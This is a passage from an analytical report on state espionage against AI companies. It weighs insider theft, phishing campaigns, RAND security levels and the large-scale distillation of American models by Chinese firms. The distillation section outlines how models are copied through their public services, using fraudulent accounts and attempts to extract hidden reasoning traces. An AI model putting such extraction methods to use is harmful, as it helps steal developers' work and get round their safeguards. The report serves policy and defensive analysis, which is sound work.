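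| Campaign | What the thieves sought | Evidence of a state's part | Routes | Start | Public |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C919 engine | Turbofan technology | Officers charged, one colleague convicted | Hacking, insiders, paid talks | January 2010 | October 2018 |
| Su Bin | Military aircraft data | Prosecutors linked hackers to China's military | Hacking with expert guidance | October 2008 | 2014 |
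| Micron | Memory-chip methods | State-owned company acquitted | Hiring | About 2015 | 2017 |
| TSMC 2-nanometre | Process secrets | None known | Former colleagues | 2023 | 2025 |
| Taiwanese chip emails | Probably chip-industry information | Proofpoint's attribution | Deceptive emails | March 2025 | July 2025 |
| Salt Typhoon | Communications | Allied agencies' attribution | Hacking | 2021 or earlier | 2024 |

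The evidence in each of the chip cases is much weaker than in the engine campaign. Proofpoint found state actors targeting several kinds of victim, but only over a few months and with no confirmed loss. In the Micron case, the theft was admitted but state direction was not proven. If an industry counted as heavily targeted only when there was a named officer, a campaign of several years and a verdict, semiconductors would not qualify. Hardly anyone in the debate would accept that, so it would be unfair to hold AI to the same standard.

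Of these features, a long pursuit of one component is the strongest evidence of motive. Thieves who only want money, or a politician's emails, have no reason to spend years on companies that make parts for the same engine. Attacks on suppliers suggest the same motive, and they may be easier to detect because a security firm with many customers can notice that the victims share a supply chain. For an AI company, the equivalent of the Oregon parts maker might be a firm that runs its data centres, labels its training data or tests its models.

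It is harder to show that a state used several routes, because someone has to connect a speaking invitation with an infected computer, and different departments usually handle the two. In Suzhou, the person best placed to make that connection was working for Chinese intelligence. Naming individual officers depends heavily on luck. Prosecutors could try Xu only because he left China for a country willing to extradite him, and intelligence services have presumably become more careful about travel since then.

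Courts have confirmed fewer losses than the number of convictions suggests. UMC admitted taking and using Micron's secrets, which is the strongest kind of evidence of a loss. The $50.1 million figure in Xu's case is a judge's estimate of what GE might have lost if the plan had worked. A conviction for an attempt is good evidence of targeting, but it can't be counted towards a total of stolen technology.

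### Years before anyone knew

Almost nine years passed between the first alleged hack in the engine campaign and the charges that made it public. Su Bin's operation became public after more than five years, Salt Typhoon's after about three, and the thefts from Micron and TSMC after roughly two. Proofpoint published its findings within months.

Part of the delay comes from the intruders' skill. Yoder and colleagues' *‘Most Prevalent’ Chinese Hackers Target Tech, Law Firms* (Bloomberg Government, 2025) reports that a suspected Chinese group goes undiscovered in a victim's network for more than a year on average. The rest comes from people who know about an intrusion but don't disclose it. The French engine maker learned of the malware in February 2014, but the American charges came more than four and a half years later. Investigators had good reason to wait, since an early announcement would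 have warned Xu not to travel to Belgium.

The method spies use also affects how long a case takes to become public. A security firm can publish a deceptive email soon after blocking it, and doing so advertises the firm's product. A case against a recruited insider may take years to build, and the employer may prefer to settle it privately. Early public evidence about any newly targeted industry will therefore include many deceptive emails and few insiders, whatever mix of the two spies actually use.

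If a foreign service had begun a campaign against an AI company at the start of 2023, soon after ChatGPT made the technology famous, the campaign would have been running for almost four years by December 2026. The engine campaign and Su Bin's, the two in the table that most resemble a serious attempt to obtain a technology, were both still secret after that long. The lack of a comparable AI case is therefore only weak evidence that no such campaign exists. Campaigns probably stay secret even longer than this on average, because the table can include only those that somebody eventually exposed.

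The timing of charges also depends on prosecutors' priorities. The engine charges were the third set in about two months against the Jiangsu officers and people working for them, and they came shortly before the Justice Department announced its China Initiative, a drive against Chinese economic espionage. The department ended the initiative in 2022 after critics complained that it encouraged discrimination against Asian Americans. Aerospace was most exposed while prosecutors were looking hard for such cases, whereas the leading AI companies became obvious targets only as the initiative was ending.

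## Known attempts by states on AI companies

The public record of state attempts on AI companies is short. It contains one criminal conviction, a few small email campaigns and several break-ins in which either the state's role or the attackers' interest in AI is doubtful. Nobody has publicly confirmed that a state has stolen the weights of a frontier model.

### An engineer at Google

The largest proven loss involved an insider. Linwei Ding joined Google as a software engineer in 2019 and began copying confidential files to a personal account in May 2022. Within weeks a Chinese start-up offered to make him its chief technology officer, and by May 2023 he was running his own AI company in China while Google still employed him. In January 2026, a jury in San Francisco convicted him of seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. Prosecutors said he had taken more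 than 2,000 pages.

The pages described the computers Google uses to train its models: its own AI chips, the network cards that connect them, and the software that makes thousands of chips work as one machine. Ding circulated a document proposing to copy Google's computing platform and improve on it. An analyst could reasonably classify the case under either semiconductors or AI.

The verdict is weaker evidence of Chinese state involvement than the name of the crime suggests. In American law, economic espionage means stealing a trade secret while intending or knowing that the theft will benefit a foreign government or a body it controls, whether or not that government asked for it. Ding had applied to a talent programme in Shanghai and written that he would help China build computing infrastructure to match the best abroad, which is good evidence of what he intended. But prosecutors charged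 nobody else, and they identified no intelligence officer who gave him instructions, as Yanjun Xu had given them in the aviation cases. On the public evidence, Ding was a non-traditional collector who also hoped to get rich.

### Emails to AI staff and policy experts

In May 2024 someone sent malware to fewer than ten people, all of whom seemed to be connected to a single leading American AI organisation. Proofpoint reported the campaign but did not name the organisation. That October, OpenAI disclosed that a suspected Chinese group called SweetSpecter had emailed a small number of its employees while posing as a ChatGPT user who needed help. OpenAI said its security systems had blocked the emails. Both accounts describe the same group and malware, and OpenAI's includes Proofpoint's copy of the email, so they almost certainly concern the same campaign.

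The evidence that a state was behind the campaign is thin. Earlier research had suggested that the malware's users spoke Chinese, and Proofpoint found similar traces, but a criminal or a freelance hacker could have left them too. Proofpoint said it could not confidently tie the emails to "a specific state objective". The choice of victims more clearly suggests an interest in AI, and Proofpoint thought the senders were probably after unpublished information about it. Axios' *Artificial intelligence experts are under cyberattack* (2024) presented the campaign as a sign that AI operators had become "prime targets" for thieves of trade secrets, but emails to fewer than ten people are weak evidence for such a broad claim.

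A 2026 campaign has a somewhat firmer link to China but a weaker one to AI technology. In February, hackers posing as a senior Anthropic employee asked an analyst at an American think tank to comment on the military use of Claude, the company's model. From July they impersonated a former White House technology official and a former State Department economist, and invited experts to join a nonexistent policy panel or help with a Senate report on AI export controls. In later messages they sent malware or tried to obtain passwords, according to Stan's *Suspected Chinese hackers posed as US AI insiders, Proofpoint says* (2026).

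Proofpoint's *Hallucinating Credibility* (2026) calls the group TA419 and describes it as aligned with China, based on the malware, the servers and the choice of targets. China has repeatedly denied American accusations of hacking. The campaign was again tiny, with fewer than ten targets at a handful of organisations, according to Reuters' *Chinese Hackers Impersonated Ex-US Official to Steal Emails From AI Experts* (2026). Proofpoint concluded that the hackers wanted to learn how the United States makes AI policy, not to steal technology. They used Anthropic's name only as bait. The campaign shows that someone, probably in China, cares about American decisions on AI, but it should not count as an attempt on an AI company.

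### Break-ins with another motive or no known state

Russia's intrusion into Microsoft's email is the case here most firmly linked to a state. Microsoft develops AI and has invested heavily in OpenAI. From November 2023, hackers whom Western governments attribute to Russia's foreign intelligence service read the emails of some of Microsoft's senior executives and of its security and legal staff. Microsoft found they were at first looking for what the company knew about them. When it disclosed the intrusion in January 2024, it had no evidence that they had reached its AI systems. By March it had found that they had also accessed some of its source code, but nothing made public suggests they were looking for AI.

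Early in 2023, a hacker got into a forum where OpenAI employees discussed their work and, according to *Closing the AI Security Gap*, obtained private information about the company's technology. The New York Times revealed the breach in July 2024 and reported that the systems on which OpenAI builds its models were not affected. OpenAI's executives believed the hacker was a private individual with no ties to a foreign government, so they told the staff and the board but not the public or the FBI. They may have been right about the hacker, but no outside investigator has published a finding confirming this.

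*Closing the AI Security Gap* also describes an incident in April 2026, when a group of unauthorised users gained access to Anthropic's Mythos Preview model on the first day of its limited release. They used access that Anthropic had given to a contractor. The group has no known link to a state. Unauthorised use of a model is much less serious than theft of its weights, because the company can cut off access once it finds out. But the incident shows that attackers can get in through a supplier, as they did through parts makers in the engine campaign.

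North Korea's job fraud at technology companies is mainly a way to earn money, so it is poor evidence of an interest in AI. CrowdStrike also found that a North Korean group called Stardust Chollima had tampered with Axios, a free software package (unrelated to the news outlet) that programmers build into their own products. It is downloaded about 100 million times a week, and CrowdStrike thinks the attack probably exposed millions of users. Any AI company that used the package was at risk, but so were shops and banks. An attack on this scale shows skill and ambition, but targeting such a widely used package is not evidence of a special interest in AI.

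The Financial Times investigation of November 2026 revealed two further incidents. Constantin mentions a listening device in an OpenAI meeting room and a Russian charged with stalking employees of Palantir, which sells data-analysis software to armed forces and intelligence agencies. Both incidents would fit state espionage, but a rival company could also have planted the device, and a stalking charge does not allege that the accused worked for a government.

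| Case | What they sought | What they got | Link to a state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linwei Ding, 2022–23 | Designs for Google's AI chips and data centres | More than 2,000 pages | Jury found intent to benefit China; no officer charged |
| OpenAI staff forum, 2023 | Unknown | Staff discussions of OpenAI's technology | Reportedly none |
| Microsoft email, 2023–24 | At first, what Microsoft knew about the hackers | Emails and some source code | Firm (Russia) |
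| SweetSpecter, 2024 | Probably unpublished information about AI | Nothing known | Suspected (China) |
| TA419, 2026 | AI policy experts' email accounts | Unclear | Proofpoint's attribution (China) |
| Axios package, 2026 | Access to the package's users | Probably access to many of them | CrowdStrike's attribution (North Korea) |
| Mythos Preview, 2026 | Use of the model | Use of the model | None known |

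Only the Ding and SweetSpecter cases involve both a probable interest in AI technology and a possible state role, and neither includes proof that a government directed the attempt.

### Few marks of a sustained campaign

No publicly known attempt on an AI company was nearly as intensive as the five-year engine campaign. SweetSpecter's attempt on OpenAI consisted of a few emails. Ding copied files for about a year, but he seems to have chosen them himself. Nobody has publicly connected an insider at an AI company with a team of hackers, and no prosecutor has named an intelligence officer in an AI case. Only one sign of heavy targeting is clearly present, the proven loss in Ding's case.

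The known evidence of state attempts is stronger for semiconductors than for AI, though by less than one might expect. Ding's case resembles the theft from Micron, where the loss was proven but state direction was not. Proofpoint observed hacking attempts in both industries, which allows a rough comparison. It reported that three Chinese state-sponsored groups emailed Taiwan's chip industry within four months of 2025. On AI technology, it reported one suspected group, which wrote to fewer than ten people. Proofpoint therefore reported more attempts on the chip industry, though not necessarily more per company.

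### RAND's security levels and the December 2026 reviews

An AI company's defences affect how much a lack of known thefts can prove. The usual way to describe those defences is the scale from RAND's 2024 study of model weights. A company reaches a given level if it could probably stop the kind of attacker RAND assigns to that level.

| Level | Attacker the company could probably stop | Rough size of the operation |
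|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateur | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professional looking for easy victims | One person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| SL3 | Crime syndicate or malicious insider | Ten people, several months, up to $1 million |
| SL4 | Leading intelligence service on a routine operation | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million |
| SL5 | The most capable services on a top-priority operation | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion |

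The step from level 3 to level 4 matters most for state espionage. A level 3 attack by ten people working for six months takes five staff-years, while RAND's level 4 attack takes 100. The hackers charged in the engine case put in up to about 27, so a company at level 3 cannot count on stopping an operation of that size. This comparison is crude because staff-years do not measure skill.

On 4 December 2026 the Financial Times reported that security reviews had put OpenAI and Anthropic at level 3 or just below it. The newspaper cited two people familiar with the matter, according to Faisal's *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (2026). Brianna Rosen, a former White House official who has studied both companies' security, said on the record that the companies were "not even fully" at level 3. Reuters could not independently verify the report.

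Anthropic objected that RAND had carried out the assessments without access to its internal systems. This is reasonable, because outsiders may miss protections that a company keeps secret, though they may also miss weaknesses. But Anthropic's own account is similar. Faisal writes that in an August risk report, the company treated sophisticated insiders, and state attackers who use chains of previously unknown software flaws, as "out of scope" for its current safeguards. It added that no frontier developer was secure enough against such attackers. Anthropic has little reason to understate its security, so this admission is better evidence than the anonymous accounts of the assessments.

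### Exposure is not an attempt

Weak defences show what a state could do if it tried, but not whether it has tried. Suppose a capable intelligence service would succeed in seven out of ten serious operations against a company at level 3. If it has mounted ten, it has probably succeeded about seven times, and if it has mounted none, it has stolen nothing. A reviewer would rate the company's defences the same in both cases.

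Some claims that China has penetrated AI companies may be persuasive because people confuse weak security with actual intrusion. In 2024 the consultancy Gladstone AI spoke to insiders at several leading companies and found security at some of them that The Washington Times (2024) called "pitiful". A year later, its founders said all the frontier companies had almost certainly been penetrated. Weak security makes that claim easier to believe, but only evidence of an intruder could confirm it.

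It would also help to compare AI companies' security ratings with those of other industries, but RAND designed its scale for model weights, and nobody has published comparable ratings for chip makers or engine manufacturers. The Australian subcontractor that had F-35 data stolen employed one person to look after its computers, and would presumably have scored far below OpenAI. AI companies may have weaker security than their secrets warrant and still be harder to steal from than many of the firms that states have stolen from.

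The reviews suggest that AI companies could seldom stop a serious attempt by a state, which makes it difficult to believe that states have made many such attempts and never got anything. With the invented success rate of seven in ten, the chance that three independent operations would all fail is 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3, or less than 3%. Real operations are not independent, since a company that discovers one will look harder for the next, but it would still be surprising if many had all failed.

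### Three explanations for the missing thefts

Bengio and colleagues found no publicly confirmed theft of model weights as of December 2025. That still appears to be true a year later, as even coverage of the December reviews discusses the theft of a leading model only as a possibility. Weights have leaked in other ways. Someone posted Meta's first Llama model online in 2023 after the company had shared it with researchers, and an employee of one of Mistral's early customers leaked a model in January 2024. Both leaks apparently came from people with permitted access, and no state is known to have been behind either.

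One explanation is that states have made few serious attempts. There is some direct evidence for this, since Google's analysts saw no direct attacks on frontier models by the state groups they tracked in 2025. Andrew Lohn suggests that China may not have needed the most advanced models badly enough to steal them. But that reason is getting weaker. On 2 December 2026 the National Security Agency warned that undisclosed discoveries by leading AI companies posed a "significant threat" to encryption, and any intelligence service would want to know what those discoveries are. Even if few states had tried by the summer of 2026, that would be a poor basis for predicting what they will do in 2027.

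Another explanation is that the attempts failed. SweetSpecter's did, as far as OpenAI knows. Companies have some incentive to publicise blocked attacks, because these make their security look good, yet very few are on the public record. Companies may keep most of them quiet to avoid telling attackers what gave them away. Failure is quite a plausible explanation for simple attempts such as deceptive emails, of which there may have been thousands. For operations on the scale of the engine campaign, it conflicts with the reviews, which suggest that the companies would have failed to stop at least some of them.

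The remaining explanation is that states have succeeded and the victims either do not know or have not told anyone. Two of the cases show how this can happen. Google, which has one of the best security teams in the industry, did not notice Ding's copying until December 2023, about 19 months after it started. OpenAI kept the breach of its forum from the public for more than a year. Neither case involved hackers from an intelligence service, who would presumably be harder to catch than an employee using a personal account.

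Silence is therefore weak evidence against theft. Suppose an analyst starts with a 50% estimate that a state has stolen something important from a frontier company. If a theft would still be secret today in eight cases out of ten, the silence should lower that estimate to about 44% (0.4 divided by 0.9). The engine campaign and Su Bin's both stayed secret for more than five years, so eight in ten is a plausible assumption for an industry that became an obvious target only around 2023.

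The calculation does not justify near-certainty that China has infiltrated AI companies. A lack of public reports can only lower the estimate slightly, so anyone who is almost certain must have another source for that confidence. It could be classified reports or conversations with people inside the companies, and some of those who make the claim do advise the government. Readers who cannot see such evidence have no good reason to be as certain.

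Thefts of training methods are more likely to have escaped notice than thefts of model weights. A large model's weights take up a lot of storage, and a company can limit how much data leaves the computers that hold them, so a thief who copies them risks setting off an alarm. A training method may fit into a short message or an engineer's memory. It would also be hard to detect a state's theft of methods by examining its country's models. Chinese developers, for example, could have reached similar results through their own research, hiring or distillation.

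The public evidence best fits the view that states have so far mounted few large operations against model weights, made many minor attempts that failed, and stolen research methods unnoticed an unknown number of times. This judgement depends heavily on Lohn's reading of Chinese motives and on what Google happened to observe. A single well-documented theft of weights would overturn the conclusion about large operations.

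### What the companies are doing

The companies' recent hiring and security measures suggest that they expect professional spies to target them. In August 2025 OpenAI appointed Aristedes Mahairas, who had spent nearly 24 years at the FBI, as its head of corporate security. Paul Nakasone, a former director of the National Security Agency, sits on its board. Anthropic set up a national security advisory council in 2025 whose members include David Cohen, who was twice a deputy director of the CIA. Meta has put its most advanced AI team in a building that is closed to other employees, and even senior vice-presidents need permission to visit. Constantin takes these details from the Financial Times investigation.

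Much of this effort focuses on people. Anthropic's warning to investors also covers staff whom state-backed actors or competitors might pressure after they join. This focus makes sense given Ding's case, and it matches American defence contractors' reports of approaches through job applications. It also costs less than rebuilding a company's computer systems.

Protection against a determined state would require much more. Mehta (2026) reports in *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* that Rosen wants the companies to cut important systems off from outside networks, control their suppliers more tightly and let fewer employees see sensitive information. These measures could slow research, so a company that adopted them alone would risk falling behind its rivals. This helps explain why executives can believe in the threat and still stop at level 3. Anne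 Neuberger, a former deputy national security adviser, thinks the companies could do a lot more and "should frankly be required to".

The draft standard by Thiergart and colleagues gives an idea of how far away level 5 is. It would place model weights in isolated areas on a network with no outside connection, inside buildings that meet the rules for handling secret government information. Nobody could enter the most sensitive areas alone. Thiergart and colleagues are unsure whether a private company can vet its staff well enough for this without the government's help. They focus first on buildings and hardware because those take years to prepare. Their group aims to enable a company to switch to level 5 within six months of deciding to.

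The companies' spending on turnstiles and former FBI officers is some evidence that they believe they are targets. But the same measures protect against rivals, leakers and thieves without state backing, and they reassure investors and officials. If the companies had found state spies inside their networks, they might have accepted more of the delays that Rosen's measures would cause. Or they might still have rejected them, because they worried more about falling behind in the race than about losing a few secrets.

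### What disclosure would settle the matter

It would be most useful for outside investigators with full access to the companies' networks to search for intruders. More reviews of the companies' defences would not answer the question. The investigators could publish their conclusion without revealing how the defences work, but they would have to state which systems they examined and how far back the records went. If a company kept its network records for only six months, finding nothing would be weak evidence that no theft took place in 2024. If thorough searches covering three years found nothing at several companies, that would be strong evidence against large undetected thefts, though they could miss an engineer who had memorised a method.

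The companies could also publish what they know about failed attempts, if they separated state hackers from ordinary fraudsters and said how confident they were in each link to a state. The experts Gekker and colleagues consulted ranked common ways of auditing AI companies' security seventh among their priorities. Their first priority was a strategy to deter states from stealing or sabotaging AI, and a government could deter theft more easily if it could point to a case.

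Governments may already know whether foreign states target AI as intensively as other strategic industries. American agencies spy on Chinese intelligence, and could learn what it has asked its hackers to find and what they have brought back. The public would learn more from an official statement that a foreign service had, or had not, obtained the weights of an American frontier model than from any company's audit, but officials would hesitate to make one because it could reveal a source. Rosen has called for the companies to receive classified assessments of the threat, which would help them choose their defences but would not inform the public.

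Anthropic's stock-market listing may lead to some disclosure of breaches. In 2023 the Securities and Exchange Commission, the American markets regulator, adopted rules requiring listed companies to report a serious breach within four business days of deciding that it was important to investors. Microsoft disclosed the Russian intrusion soon after the rules took effect. But the rules cover only breaches that a company has discovered, and they let the government delay a report for national security reasons. The government would be most likely to ask for a delay in a case such as the theft of a frontier model by a foreign intelligence service.

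## Copying AI models through their public services

Chinese AI companies have copied American models on a large scale without breaking into anyone's network. They bought access, or obtained it by fraud, and trained their own models on the American models' answers. If this copying counts as state targeting rather than commercial misconduct, it is the largest known campaign against AI companies. Few other state attempts on those companies are publicly known.

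### How distillation works

Distillation passes skills from one model, the teacher, to another, the student. Frontier Model Forum's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a brief from an industry body of AI developers, describes it as a cheap method that loses little performance. A company that wants to copy a rival's model this way takes four steps:

1. Its staff write questions or tasks in an area where the rival's model is better, such as programming.
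2. They send these to the rival's model through its public service and store the answers.
3. They throw out answers that are wrong or badly written.
4. They train their own model to reproduce the remaining answers, a stage called supervised fine-tuning, and usually continue with other kinds of training.

In the fourth step, the student receives a question and the start of a stored answer, then gives a probability to every token (a word or part of a word) that might come next. Training adjusts the student to reduce a penalty, −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability it gave to the token that came next in the teacher's answer. The penalty is 2.3 if that probability was 10% and 0.1 if it was 90%. After many thousands of answers, the student tends to produce what the teacher would have produced.

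The technique that Hinton, Vinyals and Dean named in 2015 uses more information. Their student learns to match all of the teacher's probabilities, so if the teacher gave two words similarly high probabilities, the student learns that both were reasonable. Companies that sell access to their models don't reveal enough for this, according to *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* in Interconnects, the newsletter of Nathan Lambert, who helped build the open model Olmo 3. An outside company therefore sees only the words the teacher chose.

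A model trained on another model's answers can learn more if it also gets the reasoning trace, the working that the other model writes before its answer. Developers now usually hide these traces. To test their value, OpenAI trained student models on programming and defensive security tasks. O’Shei (2026) reports in *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation* that students trained on exact traces did better than those trained on summaries.

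A student model picks up its teacher's habits along with its skills, which is why some Chinese models introduce themselves as Claude, according to Lambert's *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives*. But the company that trains the student doesn't get the teacher's weights, or learn how the rival trained the teacher, which experiments failed, or how to make thousands of chips work together. Linwei Ding took that last kind of knowledge from Google. The White House acknowledged in an April 2026 memo that the copies fall short of the originals' full capabilities, according to the Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology*.

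A distiller also has to start again whenever the rival improves its product. Anthropic released a new model while the Chinese company MiniMax was copying an older one, and within 24 hours MiniMax had moved nearly half of its traffic to the new model.

### What the agencies and the developers report

In their September 2026 advisory, the NSA, CISA and FBI write that DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI have taken billions of tokens in millions of exchanges with Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models since at least late 2024. The agencies conclude from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns that distillation is "the critical core" of how these companies develop AI, and that it greatly reduces the time and money they need.

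The agencies also describe what each company wanted. Moonshot allegedly used GPT-4o to train its Kimi K2 model and Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. Alibaba sought programming and customer-service skills for its Qwen models. *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (Stan, 2026) reports that Z.AI had extracted billions of tokens from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus by mid-2026. MiniMax copied Claude's reasoning, and its staff also used Anthropic's programming tool to write and check software. The second activity is ordinary use of the product, but by a customer Anthropic would have refused to serve.

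American companies had been complaining for some time. Just Security reports that in 2024, Microsoft's researchers saw people allegedly linked to DeepSeek extract large amounts of data through OpenAI's service. OpenAI began raising the matter privately soon after DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025. A year later, it accused DeepSeek in a memo to Congress of "ongoing efforts to free-ride" on American companies' work, according to the Taipei Times. Google also disclosed a campaign of 100,000 queries to Gemini (Uren 2026, *U.S. Vows to Fight Distillation Attacks*).

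The most detailed figures are in Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), which attributes more than 16 million exchanges with Claude to three companies using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributes over 13 million of the exchanges to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. Anthropic traced the DeepSeek accounts to specific researchers and matched Moonshot's to the public profiles of senior staff.

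By September 2026 Anthropic had accused seven Chinese companies of copying Claude, up from three in February. The seven include Alibaba and the phone maker Xiaomi. Anthropic counted 151 million exchanges with Claude in one Alibaba operation, according to ClawBeat's *Anthropic Says Seven China-Based AI Labs Ran Industrial-Scale Claude Distillation Attacks* (2026). That is about nine times the February total for all three companies, and about a thousand times DeepSeek's share of that total.

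OpenAI then published *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, which describes attempts from July 2026 to extract its models' hidden reasoning. Johnson (2026) notes in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* that OpenAI linked part of the campaign to people associated with Moonshot but offered no hard evidence.

Outsiders cannot check any of these figures, because only the developers have the records. The developers also want government action. In the same February post, Anthropic argued that distillation strengthens the case for limiting chip sales to China, a policy it has long supported. Even so, the copying almost certainly happened. Three competing American developers and three federal agencies describe much the same behaviour, and Anthropic would run a serious legal risk by inventing evidence against named companies. It is much less certain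 how important the copying was to the companies that did it.

### Dates that do not fit

The agencies' account of DeepSeek contains at least one mistake. They write that between late 2024 and mid-2025 the company distilled 12 American models to train R1 and V3. DeepSeek first released V3 in December 2024 and R1 in January 2025, when most of the 12 did not yet exist.

| American models on the list | Released | Next DeepSeek release in the V3 or R1 series |
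|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, GPT-4o | March 2023, May 2024 | V3, December 2024 |
| Claude 3.7 | February 2025 | Updated V3, March 2025 |
| "GPT-4 Mini", "GPT-4 Nano" (probably versions of GPT-4.1) | April 2025 | Updated R1, 28 May 2025 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash previews | April 2025 | Updated R1, 28 May 2025 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 22 May 2025 | Updated R1, 28 May 2025 |
| Grok 4 | 9 July 2025 | V3.1, 21 August 2025 |
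| Claude Opus 4.1, GPT-5 | 5 and 7 August 2025 | V3.1, 21 August 2025 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29 September 2025 | V3.2, December 2025 |

Later versions of DeepSeek's models explain most of the timing problem. DeepSeek kept the names R1 and V3 for updated models throughout 2025, so it could have used Claude 3.7 for an update but not for the original. The timing would sometimes have been very tight, since the updated R1 came out six days after Claude Sonnet 4. Anything taken from the models released that August and September would more plausibly have gone into V3.2.

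But later versions do not explain the period that the agencies give, which ends in "mid-2025". Nobody could have distilled GPT-5 or Claude Opus 4.1 before August 2025, or Claude Sonnet 4.5 before the end of September. The agencies may have given the wrong end date, or merged lists from several American companies without checking them. DeepSeek could still have copied the models in either case.

The dates do weaken the agencies' criticism of DeepSeek's training costs. The agencies call the company's figure of $5.6 million "misleading" because it omits the cost of distilled data. The figure comes from DeepSeek's technical report on the original V3, so only copying before December 2024 is relevant to it. GPT-4 and GPT-4o are the only models on the list that clearly existed then. OpenAI's o1, the most obvious source of reasoning traces at the time, isn't on the list. DeepSeek's report also said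 that the figure covered only the final training run, not earlier research and experiments.

Some entries for Moonshot are odd as well. One is gpt-oss-20b, whose weights OpenAI gives away under a licence that allows almost any use, including training other models. Lambert disputes a more important claim, that Moonshot took "significant" data from Claude Fable 5 for Kimi K3. He thinks Fable 5 appeared too late to affect K3, which Moonshot announced in July 2026. The agencies may know about traffic that Lambert hasn't seen, and a company can add some fine-tuning data in the last weeks before a release, but Fable 5 could hardly have shaped most of K3's training.

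### How much Chinese models owe to copying

Experiments show that distillation can raise a model's scores quickly. In early 2025 Muennighoff and colleagues trained an open Qwen model on 1,000 questions with reasoning traces from Google's Gemini. Its score on a mathematics competition for American school students rose from 27% to 50%. A model can't learn much mathematics from a thousand examples, so the training probably helped it make better use of what it had already learned.

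In the R1 paper, DeepSeek reported a larger experiment with its own models. Its researchers trained a medium-sized Qwen model on about 800,000 examples, most of them reasoning generated with R1. This model scored 73% on the same competition, not far below R1's 80%. When they instead trained the same Qwen model by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and is rewarded for good answers, it scored only 47%.

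Both experiments used a weak student and a much stronger teacher, with full access to the teacher's reasoning. A Chinese developer that already has a good reasoning model and sees only part of a rival's reasoning should gain less. The experiments also covered mathematics, where wrong answers are easy to discard.

The best public estimate for the Chinese companies themselves comes from Interconnects. If each exchange contained 10,000 to 25,000 tokens, Moonshot and MiniMax took 150 to 400 billion tokens from Claude, and MiniMax took most of them. Olmo 3's fine-tuning data totaled 20 billion tokens, so this much data could noticeably improve a model. Lambert nevertheless doubted that it was a "crucial factor", and expected DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges to make a negligible difference to its next model. That expectation seems too confident, given the gains Muennighoff's team got from a thousand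 examples. But 150,000 exchanges are very hard to reconcile with the agencies' view that distillation is the core of DeepSeek's work, unless DeepSeek took far more from OpenAI or Google than from Anthropic.

The main technical argument against the agencies is that reinforcement learning now accounts for much of a model's ability. *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026), by a researcher at the AI company Zyphra, argues that distilled answers mostly give a model a starting point, and that the big improvements come later, when the model learns from its own attempts at tasks that a computer can check. DeepSeek showed in the R1 paper that it could skip the starting point by training a version called R1-Zero with reinforcement learning alone, though this was less efficient and the result was slightly strange.

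Lambert also thinks distillation is becoming less important as companies spend more on reinforcement learning. It still helps a company entering a field where American models are far ahead, such as advanced physics. But the strongest model is often not the best one to distill, and a company that lost access to Claude could distill a good open model instead.

Both writers have something at stake. Zyphra distils other companies' models, and Lambert's work on open models depends on distillation remaining acceptable. Their technical argument is still persuasive because it relies on published training methods that other researchers can repeat.

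In the podcast *Open models recap*, Lambert and Florian Brand of the American company Prime Intellect suggest other explanations for the quality of Chinese models: lower costs, growing access to chips at home and abroad, and small teams that concentrate on one model. Chinese developers also have fewer customers to serve, which frees chips for training.

Anthropic believes that Chinese companies' rapid progress depends "in significant part" on American models. Dmitri Alperovitch, a co-founder of CrowdStrike, has made a similar claim. Both could be right even if distillation isn't at the core of any company's development. Lambert accepts one of the best arguments for their view, that distillation lets a company with too few chips use someone else's.

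Nobody has published a measurement of how much Chinese AI companies gain from distillation. Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* favours sanctions on the companies but acknowledges that the public record does not show how central distillation is to any of them. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) likewise says that the disclosures do not measure its role in China's AI sector. In July 2026, Sokhansanj (2026), in *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic*, urged policymakers to ask how much distillation contributes before they restrict AI models. Two months later, the agencies based their judgement of its contribution on the size of the campaigns. Size alone cannot support that judgement, because a company can collect a huge amount of data and gain little from it. The agencies may have better evidence that they have not released.

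New defences against distillation may show how much Chinese AI companies depend on it. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) estimates that new defences have cut the data that distillers collect from Claude by around 90 to 99%. O'Shei reports that OpenAI found attempts to extract hidden reasoning from earlier prompts succeeded 54% of the time against GPT-6 Astra but only 0.2% against GPT-6.2 Astra. If distillation is the core of Chinese development, the companies' models should fall noticeably further behind in 2027. If they keep pace, the agencies were probably wrong, unless the companies found other American models to copy.

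### Whether the copying is state targeting

Targeting requires an attempt to gain unauthorised access, and most of this copying qualifies. Anthropic does not sell Claude in China, so the companies used fraudulent accounts to reach it. Some operations also used stolen credit cards and illegally obtained access keys, according to ClawBeat. However, OpenAI states that the people behind the campaign it disrupted did not break its encryption, compromise a database or reach stored conversations. They extracted what they wanted through the service itself. Such copying is more serious than breaking a supplier's terms, but it is not a network intrusion.

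It is harder to tell whether a state is behind the copying, because the agencies have said only that the Chinese government probably knows about it.

Those who would count this copying as state targeting start with China's aims. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, argues that the Communist Party sees AI as central to its competition with the United States and "is pursuing every means" to strengthen it. Export controls have left China short of computing power, and copying helps to make up for that. The copied abilities can reach the Chinese army and intelligence services, because government policy encourages civilian companies to share technology with them. On this view, it doesn't much matter who gave the order, because the state wants the technology, knows how the companies get it and benefits from the result.

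Six companies have copied models from at least four American developers for nearly two years. A government that watches its technology industry closely could presumably have stopped them, which strengthens the argument for state involvement. But the number of companies is weak evidence of who directed them, because companies with the same shortage would probably choose the same cheap solution without instructions.

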